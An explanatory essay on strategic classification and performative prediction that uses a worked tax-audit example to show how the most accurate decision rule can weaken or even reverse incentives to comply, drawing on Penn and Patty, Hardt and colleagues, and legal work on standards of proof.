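# How the most accurate decision rule can punish compliance and reward gaming

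## What a decision rule observes and what the judged can change

Many institutions use rules to make decisions. A bank grants or refuses a loan, a school admits or rejects an applicant, a tax office chooses which returns to audit, and an AI company passes or fails each new model on a set of tests. None of these institutions can directly observe what it cares about, so each relies on evidence. The people or models being judged often have some information about which evidence counts, and change their behavior because of it. Strategic classification and performative prediction, two young fields of computer science, study the effects of these changes. So does screening theory, an older branch of economics, which asks how a party who lacks information can get others to reveal it through their choices. This work has found that the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has adapted to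 it can give people less reason to behave well than a less accurate rule would, and sometimes gives them a reason to behave badly.

### The tax office and its score

Tax audits are a convenient real example. For the algorithmic part of its audit selection, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has historically relied on a classifier that predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) says the agency aims to pick returns on which examiners are likely to find noncompliance. TIGTA found that one IRS division chose most of the returns it examined using a score called the Discriminant Function. Real tax offices also want revenue. In 2024, the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, found that the IRS had measured the success of a pilot by revenue gained, which reflects how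 much people underpaid as well as whether they did. For simplicity, the tax office in the examples below aims only to be right about who complied, as often as possible.

For each return, this office sees one number, the score. Compliant taxpayers' scores follow a bell curve centred on 1, and noncompliant taxpayers' scores follow one centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap a good deal because honest people's finances sometimes look strange and dishonest people's sometimes look ordinary. Still, the higher the score, the better the odds that the return is honest. Most of the theory assumes this property, called the monotone likelihood ratio.

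A decision rule, or classifier, maps each score to a verdict. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, name tax compliance as a setting that fits their model, and they count "no audit" as the favourable decision. Here, accepting a return means leaving it alone, and rejecting it means auditing it. (An auditor might well call a suspicious-looking return "positive" instead.) The familiar kind of rule, a positive threshold rule, accepts every score above a cutoff, while a negative threshold rule accepts every score below a cutoff. A two-cut rule accepts only the scores inside a middle band, or only those outside it. Rules may also use chance, auditing returns at some scores with a probability between zero and one.

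Suppose 1,000 people file, 800 of them honestly, and the office accepts scores above 0.5. The verdicts then fall into four groups:

| | No audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Complied (800) | 553 true positives | 247 false negatives |
| Did not comply (200) | 62 false positives | 138 true negatives |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of compliers whom the rule accepts: 553 of 800, or 69%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of noncompliers whom it accepts, 62 of 200, or 31%. The compliance rate, which statisticians call the base rate or prevalence, is 80%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 691 of 1,000, or 69%. In general,

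accuracy = compliance rate × TPR + (1 − compliance rate) × (1 − FPR).

TPR and FPR depend only on the rule and on how scores arise. Accuracy also depends on how many of the returns are honest. With 800 honest returns, most of the office's mistakes are needless audits of honest people, so a more lenient cutoff gets more verdicts right. At −0.9 the office leaves 777 compliers and 163 noncompliers alone and gets 814 verdicts right, which is about the best any cutoff can do with this pile. If the pile has only 200 honest returns, the same cutoff gets 34% of verdicts right, although its TPR and FPR are unchanged.

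### Complying, cheating and doing nothing

So far the groups of 800 and 200 have been fixed, but taxpayers can choose which group to join and can also try to change their scores.

*Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) models people who can comply, cheat or do nothing. A taxpayer who complies keeps records, reports all her income and pays what she owes. This tends to raise her score, and it changes the correct verdict on her from "audit" to "leave alone". A taxpayer who cheats leaves income off his return, learns what ordinary returns look like and spreads a false deduction over several lines to match. His score rises too, but the correct verdict on him is still "audit". Doing nothing takes no effort and changes neither the score nor the correct verdict. In the model, the burden of complying varies from person to person, and only the person knows how large it is. Cheating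 carries some fraction of that burden and produces scores that lie, on the whole, between those of compliers and those of people who do nothing. For some people the burden of complying is negative, meaning they would rather comply even if nobody checked.

The model leaves out some features of a real tax system. The tax code is complicated enough that some people make mistakes, and *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* distinguishes them from people who evade tax wilfully. An announced rule may give people who make mistakes a reason to take more care, but they have not chosen to break the law. Penn and Patty also limit their account to behaviour that people can still choose, such as continuing tax compliance. It does not cover a past conviction or a medical diagnosis, because a rule announced today cannot change either.

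Where quality comes in degrees, researchers speak of improvement instead of compliance. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, define improvement as action that raises both the observable features and the true attributes behind them, and gaming as action that raises only the features. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, gives the examples of a borrower who opens more credit cards to raise a credit score without becoming more creditworthy, and an applicant who becomes a better student by studying harder to pass an admission threshold. Gaming in this sense is often legal. "Cheating" here covers both lawful and unlawful moves, because what matters for the rule is whether the move changed the correct verdict.

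Research on strategic classification began by studying only gaming. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. The paper models this as a game in which Jury publishes a classifier and Contestant, having seen it, may alter his features at a cost before Jury classifies him. Jury succeeds when its verdict on the altered features matches the correct label for the *original* ones, and looks for the classifier that succeeds most often when Contestant makes his best response. Because the correct label depends on the original features, buying books can never make a child a better student in this game. Earlier research on spam filters and intrusion detection had studied similar problems,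 and some of it treated the contest as zero-sum, with one side's gain always the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues thought this a poor fit for admissions, where the school and a good applicant both gain when the applicant gets in.

Strategic classification is one special case of performative prediction, a much broader field that Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020. Performative prediction allows the use of a predictive model to change the data in almost any way, even if nobody is gaming the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that names the fastest route, which then becomes slow because so many drivers take it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the change can show up in people's features, in their labels (what is actually true of them), or in both.

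For audits, the labels matter most, and the usual term for changes in them, "outcome performativity", has two meanings. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, use it for cases where a person's features stay fixed and the decision changes what happens next. For example, a school predicts that a student will drop out and gives her extra help, and she graduates. They state that this meaning does not capture strategic classification. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, uses the term for any setting in which a person's true behaviour responds to the rule. In her example, a taxpayer acts before the verdict because she knows it is coming, and the score then reflects what she did. Penn's meaning is the one that applies to the tax office and to the claim that an accurate rule can discourage compliance.

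### Who moves first

In Penn and Patty's model, the taxpayer first learns what complying would cost her. The tax office, which knows only how such costs and scores are distributed across the population, then announces its rule. The taxpayer decides what to do, she receives a score, and the office applies the rule it announced. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other replies with full knowledge of the move. (Penn and Patty place the 2015 paper by Hardt and colleagues among models in which the two sides adjust to each other's past moves, but in that paper's own definition, Jury publishes first.) A rule is performatively optimal if it does best in such a game once every reply is counted, and performatively stable if it is only the best rule for the data it has itself produced.

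Moving first helps the office little without commitment, which means keeping to the announced rule after people have responded. If a rule works so well that almost everyone complies, then once the returns are in, nearly every low score belongs to an honest person with odd finances, and the office would make fewer mistakes by auditing nobody. But if taxpayers expect the office to audit nobody, they have no reason to comply. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, found that a judge whose rule uses chance has a similar incentive to switch rules after people have responded, unless it is bound to the promised odds.

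Announcing a rule also lets the judge predict how people will respond to it. If the rule is secret, people respond to their own guesses about it, and the judge may not know what those guesses are. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines this problem. Hardt and colleagues add that secrets leak and that outsiders can often reconstruct a rule from its decisions. Most of the theory therefore assumes a public rule. This assumption favors the judge, who can plan with full knowledge of the consequences, so the failures are harder to blame on ignorance.

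### Three ways a rule can fail its purpose

Suppose the tax office exists to get people to pay their taxes, and it judges its work by how accurate its decisions are. A decision rule can then fall short in several ways.

The most accurate rule can give people too little incentive to comply. At the cutoff of 0.5, complying raises a taxpayer's chance of escaping an audit from 31% to 69%. This difference of 38 points, TPR minus FPR, is the incentive gap. At the lenient cutoff of −0.9, which suited a pile of mostly honest returns, the chance rises from 82% to 97%, a gap of about 15 points. The gap's value to a taxpayer depends on the net reward, *r*, which is the value to her of being accepted instead of rejected. If the smaller gap leads 200 of the 800 honest taxpayers to stop complying, the lenient rule's accuracy drops from 81% to 66%, below the 69% that the stricter cutoff would have achieved.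 If the office audits nobody, the gap is zero and only people who would have complied anyway do so.

A decision rule can also reward noncompliance. Suppose the office accepts only scores *below* −1.5. About 7% of noncompliers score that low and fewer than 1% of compliers do, so complying makes an audit more likely. Penn proves that a rule of this form can still be the most accurate one available. Penn and Patty's 2026 paper offers a criterion that forbids such rules, "aligned incentives", under which classification must never lower any group's compliance below what it would be with no incentive from the rule.

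The remaining failure is that a rule with a healthy incentive gap can still treat an honest person worse than someone of equal quality who games the rule. Two shopkeepers have each underpaid by $500 because they misread the same clause of the tax code. One files her return as it stands. The other suspects that his figures look odd and rearranges them until they look typical. Both should be audited, but the rule audits only her. TPR and FPR do not reveal this, because both shopkeepers are in the same row of the table and the rates average over the row.

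The reversal in which a rule rewards noncompliance resembles Goodhart's law but works differently. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law from a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, through a rewording by Keith Hoskin, to Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, once parents buy books for show and leave them unread in the attic, the school learns little from counting them. In Penn's model, the score still separates compliers from noncompliers exactly as well as before, and the judge foresees how everyone will respond and picks the rule *because* of that response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a judge can lower its error by learning to predict the present population better, or by steering the population towards one that is easier to predict.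 If almost nobody complies, an office that audits almost everybody is almost always right. If the office wanted compliance and used accuracy as a stand-in, one could still call this Goodhart's law, with accuracy as the measure and compliance as the goal. That explains less about an office that wanted accuracy all along, because its measure and its goal were the same.

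## The incentive gap: how much a rule pays for compliance

If complying costs every taxpayer something, an office that cares only about accuracy can get every verdict right by announcing that it will audit everybody. It then treats honest and dishonest taxpayers the same, so nobody gains by paying what she owes, and nobody pays it. Every return is false, and the office correctly rejects them all. If the office had announced that it would audit nobody, taxpayers would have behaved the same way, and all its verdicts would have been wrong.

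In practice some people would pay without any audits, so the trick isn't perfectly accurate. Penn calculates the highest accuracy a rule can reach if it offers no incentive, meaning that its TPR and FPR are equal. The most accurate such rule accepts everyone if at least half the population would comply unprompted, and rejects everyone otherwise. If 16% would comply unprompted, rejecting everyone is 84% accurate. An office that seeks accuracy will then adopt a rule that offers an incentive only if it is more than 84% accurate.

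### What complying is worth to a taxpayer

Write *c* for what complying would cost a particular taxpayer in money, time and trouble, and measure the net reward *r* in the same units. If she complies, the office leaves her alone with probability TPR, so she can expect *r* × TPR − *c*. If she does not, she can expect *r* × FPR. In Penn and Patty's model she complies when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which is to say when

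*c* ≤ *r* × (TPR − FPR).

The right-hand side is the incentive gap multiplied by the net reward, and it is the most that anyone will bear in order to comply. People whose costs lie below it comply and people whose costs lie above it do not. If *F*(*x*) stands for the share of the population whose cost is at most *x*, then

compliance rate = *F*(*r* × (TPR − FPR)).

When the gap is zero this becomes *F*(0), the share who would comply with no incentive from the rule, which Penn and Patty call sincere prevalence. A positive gap lifts compliance above that level and a negative gap pushes it below. The taxpayer in this model cares whether the office audits her, and not whether it has judged her correctly. Penn and Patty think that many other kinds of preference would also lead to incentives that depend on TPR and FPR. (If a judge's verdicts serve to train an AI model, the same difference between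 the two rates affects how strongly training favours compliance.)

From here on, the tax office example uses numbers from one of Penn and Patty's examples. Scores follow the two bell curves already described, centred on 1 for compliers and 0 for noncompliers. Being left alone is worth *r* = 4. The cost of complying follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. (Penn and Patty write this as Normal(1/2, 1/2). The second number in that notation should be the variance, but their results can be reproduced only if it is the standard deviation.) A cost of zero is one standard deviation below the mean, so 16% of taxpayers would comply unprompted.

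If the office now accepts scores above 0.5, the gap is again 38 points, or 0.383 more exactly. Multiplying by 4 makes compliance worth 1.53 to everyone. That is less than the cost of complying only for people whose costs are more than two standard deviations above average, so 98% comply.

### Where the gap is largest

No other rule could have got more than 98% to comply, because no other rule has a larger gap between TPR and FPR. Accepting a narrow band of scores adds to TPR the share of compliers who score in it, and adds to FPR the share of noncompliers who do. The gap therefore grows only if compliers are more likely than noncompliers to score in that band. It is largest when the office accepts every score at which the compliers' curve is higher and rejects the rest. Under the monotone likelihood ratio assumption, the curves cross only once, so this rule is a single cutoff at the crossing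 point. For the tax office, that is 0.5, halfway between the two centres.

The argument does not use *F*, so the best cutoff for compliance does not depend on how many people comply. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* for a court that wants to minimize crime. In their model, people decide whether to commit a crime, and the court sees noisy evidence about each person and convicts according to a rule it has announced. People may differ in what they gain from crime, what they lose if convicted and how much they value staying honest, but each decides by comparing a single number of her own with the gap between a guilty person's chance of conviction and an innocent person's. The court minimizes crime by making that gap as large as possible, so it should convict exactly when a guilty person would be more likely than an innocent one to produce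 the evidence. The same cutoff applies to every demographic group, whatever its crime rate, unless the evidence is more informative about some groups than others, in which case each group has its own.

A judge who takes behaviour as given and wants only to be right will act differently. Suppose 80% of returns are honest in one town and 20% in another, and the office treats these rates as fixed. It should then accept a return whenever the score and the town together make honesty more likely than not. The cutoff is again the lenient −0.9 in the honest town but about 1.9 in the dishonest one, so a return that scores 0 passes in the first town and leads to an audit in the second.

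Jung and colleagues point out that the town's base rate is informative about a taxpayer but outside her control, so a rule that relies on it makes the outcome depend less on what she does. The honest town's cutoff, as before, leaves a gap of only about 15 points. In the dishonest town, complying raises her chance of escaping an audit from 3% to 18%, which is also a gap of about 15 points. The lenient office in the honest town and the harsh one in the dishonest town therefore deter equally badly. A common cutoff of 0.5 would give a gap of 38 points in both towns. Penn observes more generally that any positive gap smaller than the largest one comes from exactly two cutoffs, one on each side of the crossing point.

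In practice, offices examine only some of the people they judge. Jung and colleagues extend their model to a court that sees evidence only about people whom the police have inspected, so the incentive to stay honest is the gap multiplied by the chance of an inspection. The court's best cutoff doesn't change. The police, however, want as many successful inspections as possible, so they search whichever group offends most until crime rates are equal across the groups. If the groups' incentives differ only by a constant shift, this division of searches minimizes crime when each extra unit of deterrence prevents less crime than the one before, but is the worst possible division when each extra unit prevents more. The same question arises for the IRS, which also aims its examinations at returns where it expects to find noncompliance.

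### The same cutoff in courts of law

Legal scholars had already debated this cutoff, which they call the standard of proof. In *Deterrence versus judicial error*, Demougin, Fluet and colleagues (2005) argue that, given the rules of evidence, the common-law standard may well provide the strongest possible incentive to behave. They reject the usual view in the legal literature that it minimizes expected error. They interpret the stricter but vaguer standard of civil-law countries as a compromise between providing incentives and avoiding error for its own sake.

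Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, disputes the claim that the common-law rule, preponderance of the evidence, maximizes deterrence. Under that rule, a court finds against a defendant if he more likely than not did what he is accused of. Kaplow takes this to be a judgement that considers everything, including the base rate of such acts. The reading matters because a court that asks only whether the evidence fits guilt better than innocence is using the crossing point, while one that asks whether the defendant is probably guilty is using the rule that minimizes errors for a given population.

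Deffains and Fluet (2012) found that when people also care about their reputations, the crossing point is no longer the best cutoff even for compliance. A standard of proof stronger than preponderance is then the most effective at making them take due care. The simple model leaves this out because it treats *r* as a constant. If neighbours and customers draw conclusions from a verdict, the value of a good verdict depends on how the court reaches it, and changing the cutoff changes *r* as well as the gap.

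Kaplow also objects to maximizing compliance as a goal. In the models so far, wrongly punishing the innocent matters only because it reduces the advantage of innocence over guilt. But people can also respond by giving up a useful activity. Doctors may turn away high-risk patients for fear of mistaken malpractice verdicts, and firms may avoid a price promotion that a competition authority could mistake for misconduct. Similarly, someone might never open an honest cash business that would often look suspicious to the tax office. Once Kaplow adds this chilling effect, the best cutoff depends on how harmful the bad act is, how often people have the chance to do the good one, and how much is lost when they refrain, none of which affects the crossing point. Kaplow considers this richer model the relevant one in a wide range of settings and calls the simpler model's lesson misleading for anyone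 designing a legal system.

### Three rules compared

Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, cite tax audits as a case where accuracy and behavioural goals pull against each other, since algorithms that the IRS designed to detect under-reporting also deter fraud. In the running example the conflict looks like this:

| Rule | TPR | FPR | Incentive gap | Compliance rate | Accuracy |
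|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0% | 0% | 0 | 16% | 84% |
| Accept scores above 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 98% | 69% |
| Accept scores above −0.26 | 90% | 60% | 29 points | 91% | 85% |

The cutoff of 0.5 maximizes compliance, and −0.26 is the most accurate cutoff for a rule that accepts high scores. (A rule that accepts only *low* scores is slightly more accurate still.) Out of 1,000 taxpayers, the 0.5 cutoff leaves only 20 who do not comply, but it produces 309 mistakes, 303 of them audits of honest people. Moving to −0.26 cuts the mistakes to 148 and raises the number of noncompliers to 89.

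Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an audit burdens an honest person and how much an unpaid tax bill costs everyone else. Accuracy counts the two kinds of mistake equally, and the 69 people who have stopped complying affect it only by changing the number of mistakes. A tax office that needs to raise revenue might well prefer the rule that makes 309 mistakes.

The first and third rows are more troubling. Their accuracies are 84.1% and 85.2%, a difference an evaluator could easily attribute to chance, yet nearly everybody pays under one rule and hardly anybody does under the other. An office that recorded only its accuracy would have little reason to notice which rule it was using.

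The office might even drift from a working rule towards the useless one. As the cutoff rises from −0.26, accuracy falls to a low of about 42% near a cutoff of 1.5, where 82% of taxpayers still comply but most of those who comply are audited. Beyond that point accuracy climbs again, because compliance collapses and more of the audits fall on people who haven't complied. At a cutoff of 2.5, the office is right 71% of the time and 30% of taxpayers comply. If it then raises the cutoff in small steps and waits each time for people to respond, its accuracy will improve at every step until it audits everyone.

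### Why the two aims almost never agree

Patty and Penn (2025), in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*, show that the difference between the two cutoffs in the example is not an accident of the numbers. In their proof, they start at the crossing point and work out how accuracy changes if the office raises the cutoff very slightly.

Two things could change. Some people might switch between complying and not complying, and the people whose scores lie right at the cutoff now get an audit. The first change drops out. At the crossing point the gap is at its peak, and near a peak a small step sideways causes almost no change in height, so almost nobody changes their behaviour. That leaves the people at the cutoff. Call the compliance rate π, and let *g*₁ and *g*₀ be the heights of the compliers' and noncompliers' curves at that score. Rejecting these people loses the office correct verdicts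 in proportion to π × *g*₁ and gains it correct verdicts in proportion to (1 − π) × *g*₀. At the crossing point the curves have the same height, *g*, so accuracy changes at the rate

(1 − π) × *g* − π × *g* = (1 − 2π) × *g*.

This is zero only if exactly half the population complies. The office can raise its accuracy by being more lenient than the crossing point if more than half comply, or stricter if fewer than half do.

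For the tax office, 98% comply at the crossing point, so the pull towards leniency is about as strong as it can be. Lowering the cutoff from that point, 0.5, to 0.4 raises accuracy from 69.1% to 72.4%, while the compliance rate falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Further reductions add less accuracy and lower compliance more, and at −0.26 it is no longer worth lowering the cutoff.

The slope condition is also only a minimum requirement for the two aims to agree. If being left alone were worth about 1.31 instead of 4, exactly half the population would comply at the cutoff of 0.5, and moving the cutoff slightly in either direction would not improve accuracy. But the rule would still be only 69% accurate, compared with 84% for rejecting everyone.

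Patty and Penn formalize "almost never" by saying that the cases of agreement form a *finitely shy* set. Each possible population is a point in a space whose coordinates are the parameters of the cost distribution, such as its mean and spread. The populations in which half the people comply at the crossing point take up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. A population drawn at random has probability zero of being one of them, and an arbitrarily small change in the parameters will generally move a population out of the set. In the running example, with the spread of costs held at 0.5, the mean cost would have to be exactly 1.53 for half the people to comply at the crossing point.

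The formal statement applies to families of distributions that meet certain conditions. One condition, taken literally, requires that averaging the parameters of two members also averages their curves. Bell curves don't meet it, since the average of two separate bell curves can have two humps. The conclusion still holds for bell curves, because half the population complies at the crossing point only when the mean cost equals *r* times the largest gap, and this condition defines a line in the space of means and spreads.

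Patty and Penn stress that the result does not come from a judge who breaks promises or has peculiar goals. In many standard models of rewards and effort, the most motivating policy and the most accurate one are the same, partly because the judge chooses the reward after the effort is over. Patty and Penn's judge commits in advance, which can only help, yet the two policies still differ. They explain that the most accurate rule always depends on the share of people the judge expects to comply, while the best rule for compliance does not.

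### How far apart the two rules can be

The theorem proves that the distance between the rules is almost never zero, but it does not establish how large the distance is, so calling the accurate rule "bad for compliance" overstates the result. The accurate cutoff of −0.26 raises compliance from 16% with no incentive to 91%, which is seven percentage points below what the best possible rule achieves.

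In a second example from Penn's 2025 paper, *r* = 5 and costs have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate positive threshold is about −0.1, at which 81% comply and 79% of verdicts are correct. A cutoff at the crossing point would raise compliance to 88% but lower accuracy to 69%. Choosing the most accurate threshold instead again reduces compliance by about seven points and increases accuracy by about ten.

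Better evidence can make the conflict negligible in practice. If compliers' scores in the running example centre on 4 instead of 1, with the same costs and rewards, the two curves hardly overlap. With the cutoff at the new crossing point, 2, practically everyone complies and the office is right 98% of the time. If the office lowers the cutoff to 0.3, its accuracy rises above 99.9% and more than 99.9% of people still comply, so the choice between the two cutoffs hardly matters, even though they are further apart than before.

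Higher stakes can also help. Penn and Patty point out that institutions often choose the size of the fine or benefit along with the rule, so *r* need not be fixed. If the tax office raised *r* from 4 to 5.2 and kept the cutoff at −0.26, 98% would comply, as many as under the best rule at the old stakes, and accuracy would rise to 89%. An office that wanted only accuracy would then relax its cutoff to about −0.4, and compliance would fall to 96%, still above the original 91%. But the heavier penalty would also fall on honest people whom the office audits by mistake, and Kaplow's doctors and shopkeepers would have more reason to avoid the office.

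Small changes can also make the conflict very large. If the average cost of complying rises from 0.5 to 0.6, with *r* = 4 and the original scores, the increase is only one fortieth of the reward. Compliance barely changes under the crossing-point rule, at 97%. But the most accurate ordinary cutoff now gets only 84% of verdicts right, while rejecting everyone gets 88% right because fewer people would comply unprompted. An office choosing between these rules by accuracy alone would switch to auditing everybody, and compliance would fall to 12%.

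## Accurate rules that reward low scores

A tax office that audits everybody gives taxpayers no reason to comply, but it can sometimes get more verdicts right by giving them a reason to not comply. It does this with a negative threshold rule, which audits every return except those that look most dishonest. If behaviour were fixed, the office would never need anything but a positive threshold, a result that Penn traces to decision theory of the 1970s. When people respond to the rule, negative thresholds are also worth considering.

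### Why a single cutoff is enough

Penn proves that for any decision rule, some positive or negative threshold rule is at least as accurate. "Audit everybody" and "audit nobody" count as threshold rules with an infinitely high or low cutoff. Penn assumes that people either comply or do not, that their costs vary continuously, and that a higher score always means compliance is more likely.

The compliance rate, π, depends on a decision rule only through the rule's incentive gap, so all rules with the same gap produce the same π. Choosing among them only requires finding the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

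A mistake is either a complier whom the office rejects or a noncomplier whom it accepts, so the share of wrong verdicts is π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR. Since TPR equals FPR plus the gap, this can be rewritten as

share of wrong verdicts = π × (1 − gap) + (1 − 2π) × FPR.

The first term is the same for every rule in the family, so accuracy can differ only through FPR. If fewer than half the population complies, the most accurate rule is the one with the lowest FPR. If more than half complies, it is the one with the highest FPR. The gap between TPR and FPR is fixed, so a higher FPR raises TPR by the same amount, and there are more compliers to classify correctly than noncompliers to misclassify. If exactly half complies, all the rules are equally accurate.

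We still need to show that cutoffs have the lowest and highest FPR. Any positive gap below the maximum can come from either of two positive thresholds, one strict and one lenient. The strict cutoff accepts only the highest scores, which have the most compliers per noncomplier. It therefore reaches the gap while accepting the fewest noncompliers, which gives it the lowest FPR in the family. The lenient cutoff rejects only the lowest scores, which have the most noncompliers per complier. It therefore reaches the gap while rejecting the fewest compliers, which gives it the highest TPR in the family and hence the highest FPR. One of the two cutoffs must be at least as accurate as the rule we started with.

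Suppose the tax office in the running example audits every return that scores below 0.5 and a random quarter of the rest. Then 90% of taxpayers comply and 54% of verdicts are right. The two cutoffs with the same gap also lead 90% to comply, but 44% of verdicts are right under the strict one (about 1.29) and 85% under the lenient one (about −0.29).

The argument for a negative gap is the same with the scale reversed. The two candidate rules accept scores *below* a cutoff, and if fewer than half the population complies, the better rule accepts only the very lowest scores. If the gap is zero, the office's best rule is to accept everyone or no one.

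Penn and Patty extend the theorem to any aim that puts a fixed value on each of the four kinds of verdict. The same reasoning covers this, because with the gap held fixed, the total value still changes in a straight line as FPR changes, so one end of the line is always best. (The theorem does not survive the addition of cheating, which can make a two-cut rule the most accurate.)

The December 2025 version of the paper also states the theorem for a judge who may accept only a limited share of people, such as a school with a fixed number of places. The theorem does not hold in general for such a judge. The share of people accepted is FPR + π × gap, so a quota limits FPR. When most people comply, the school wants a high FPR, but the limit can stop the school partway between the two cutoffs.

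Suppose the school can accept 30% of applicants. Compliers' scores centre on 2 and noncompliers' on 0, again with a standard deviation of 1. Sixty percent of applicants would comply anyway, and the rest comply only if it raises their chances of acceptance by about 30 percentage points. If everyone complied, the school would have to wrongly reject 70% of applicants, so it should keep the increase below 30 points. The best single cutoff within this limit is about 2.5, which leaves more than a third of the places empty and gets 58% of verdicts right. Accepting only scores between 1.1 and 2.25 fills almost all the places and gets 60% right. The published proof overlooks cases like this, in which the conditions for a best rule do not determine the verdict on any score. Penn now refers readers to a 2026 version of the joint paper, which she describes as covering quotas and any number of behaviours.

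### Leaving the most suspicious returns alone

The theorem reduces the search to two kinds of rule but does not settle which kind wins. In the running example, where the most accurate positive threshold is −0.26, Penn and Patty find that the most accurate negative threshold is −1.55, and that it is the more accurate of the two. For every 1,000 taxpayers, the two rules lead to these verdicts (rounding puts one total off by one):

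| | Accept scores above −0.26 | Accept scores below −1.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Complied, left alone (correct) | 817 | fewer than 1 |
| Complied, audited (mistake) | 95 | 74 |
| Did not comply, left alone (mistake) | 53 | 56 |
| Did not comply, audited (correct) | 35 | 869 |
| **Compliance rate** | 91% | 7% |
| **Accuracy** | 85% | 87% |

Under the negative threshold, the incentive gap is about minus 5.5 points. At these stakes, that is enough to cause more than half of the people who would have complied unprompted to give up.

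The office is also wrong about almost every return it does not audit. All its accuracy comes from the audits, most of which correctly find that the taxpayer has not complied.

In Penn's example with *r* = 5, the best negative threshold is about −1.4, and 13% of people comply. The accuracy of this threshold is about 0.798, compared with 0.787 for the positive threshold. The paper reports 0.801 for the negative threshold because it rounds the compliance rate before the last step.

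### Why it can pay to discourage compliance

Penn and Patty explain the result by noting that classification is hardest when half the population complies. The judge then has only the score to go on. With the tax office's scores and a fixed compliance rate of 50%, no rule gets more than 69% of verdicts right. The best rule gets 81% right when the rate is 20% or 80%, and 93% when it is 7%. The hardest rate is 50% here because the two score curves are mirror images, and it may differ with other curves. A judge with noisy evidence can therefore gain accuracy by making people behave more alike, whether they comply more or less.

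The number of people who would comply unprompted determines whether it is easier to improve accuracy by encouraging compliance or discouraging it. Here, 159 of every 1,000 taxpayers would comply unprompted. If the office audits everybody, its only mistakes are the 159 audits of honest people. It could reduce those mistakes by auditing fewer honest people, or by discouraging compliance so that fewer people are honest.

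Suppose it takes the second course and begins to spare the very lowest scores, where there are hardly any compliers. The first percentage point of negative gap leads about 1.9% of the population to stop complying. Each of those people would have been an honest taxpayer wrongly audited, and is now a dishonest one rightly audited. The cost is that the office wrongly accepts about 0.84% of the population, so the trade is worth making. In general, if *f*(0) is the density of people whose cost of complying is close to zero, the trade is worth starting when

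*r* × *f*(0) > 1 − *F*(0).

For the tax office, the left side is 1.94 and the right side is 0.84. As the cutoff rises, fewer people can still be discouraged from complying, and more of the scores below it belong to compliers. At −1.55, the gains and losses from raising it further balance. By then 84 people have stopped complying and the office has wrongly accepted 56, so it makes about 28 fewer mistakes than if it audited everybody.

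The office has to reward the lowest scores because rewarding people at random would produce mistakes without changing anyone's incentives, and rewarding high scores would encourage compliance. In their lecture slides *Algorithmic Classification*, Penn and Patty call a negative threshold the "cheapest" way to induce noncompliance, since it gives the strongest incentive not to comply for the fewest misclassifications. In the example, a noncomplier is about 11 times as likely as a complier to score below −1.55.

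Under the positive threshold, the office must continue to audit low scores to keep most people complying, even though most low scores now belong to honest people. This is why the rule produces 95 audits of honest people.

If most people would comply unprompted, both considerations favour an ordinary rule that accepts high scores. Suppose complying costs the average taxpayer −0.5 instead of 0.5, so that 84% would comply anyway. If the office accepts every score above about −1, 98% of people comply and 96% of verdicts are correct. The office can raise compliance a little by auditing only a few very suspicious returns.

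Between these cases, a small change can switch which rule is most accurate. If the average cost of complying in the original example falls from 0.5 to 0.45, a drop of one eightieth of the reward, the ordinary rule becomes the most accurate, with 86.0% of verdicts right against 85.6% for the rule that rewards low scores. An office that always used the most accurate rule would then switch to the ordinary one, and compliance would rise from 7% to 92%. Higher stakes can have the same effect. If being left alone is worth 5.2 instead of 4, the best positive threshold is about one percentage point more accurate than the best negative one.

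### Coarse evidence and deliberate chance

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy* (Penn and Patty, 2023) used an earlier version of the model, in which the designer sees only a flag, either "complied" or "did not comply", that is correct with some fixed probability. Penn and Patty found that if the stakes are high enough, the designer can bring compliance close to either 0% or 100% by choosing how to respond to the flag. The designer can also make nearly all verdicts true positives, or nearly all of them true negatives.

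A judge who sees only a two-valued flag may have to decide some cases at random. Suppose the tax office sees only a flag that is right 69% of the time, the same rate as its 0.5 cutoff. Accepting everyone flagged as dishonest would be very inaccurate. But if the office exempts about 6% of them by lot and audits everyone else, it gets 84.7% of verdicts right, slightly more than the 84.1% it would get by auditing everybody. The best rule that encourages compliance gets only about 74% right. In their account of the journal article that followed, Penn and Patty describe such noise as a strategic choice that manipulates behaviour. An office that sees the full score doesn't need a lottery, because it can pick out a small group of people with an extreme cutoff.

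### Who could use such a rule

Under the negative threshold, the office audits 943 of every 1,000 returns, compared with 130 under the positive one. No real tax office could afford that, and maximizing accuracy ignores the cost of audits. An office that can audit at most half of all returns would have to accept so many dishonest ones that the negative threshold would lose its advantage. This limits the result to cases in which rejection costs little or is the normal outcome, such as applications for scarce grants.

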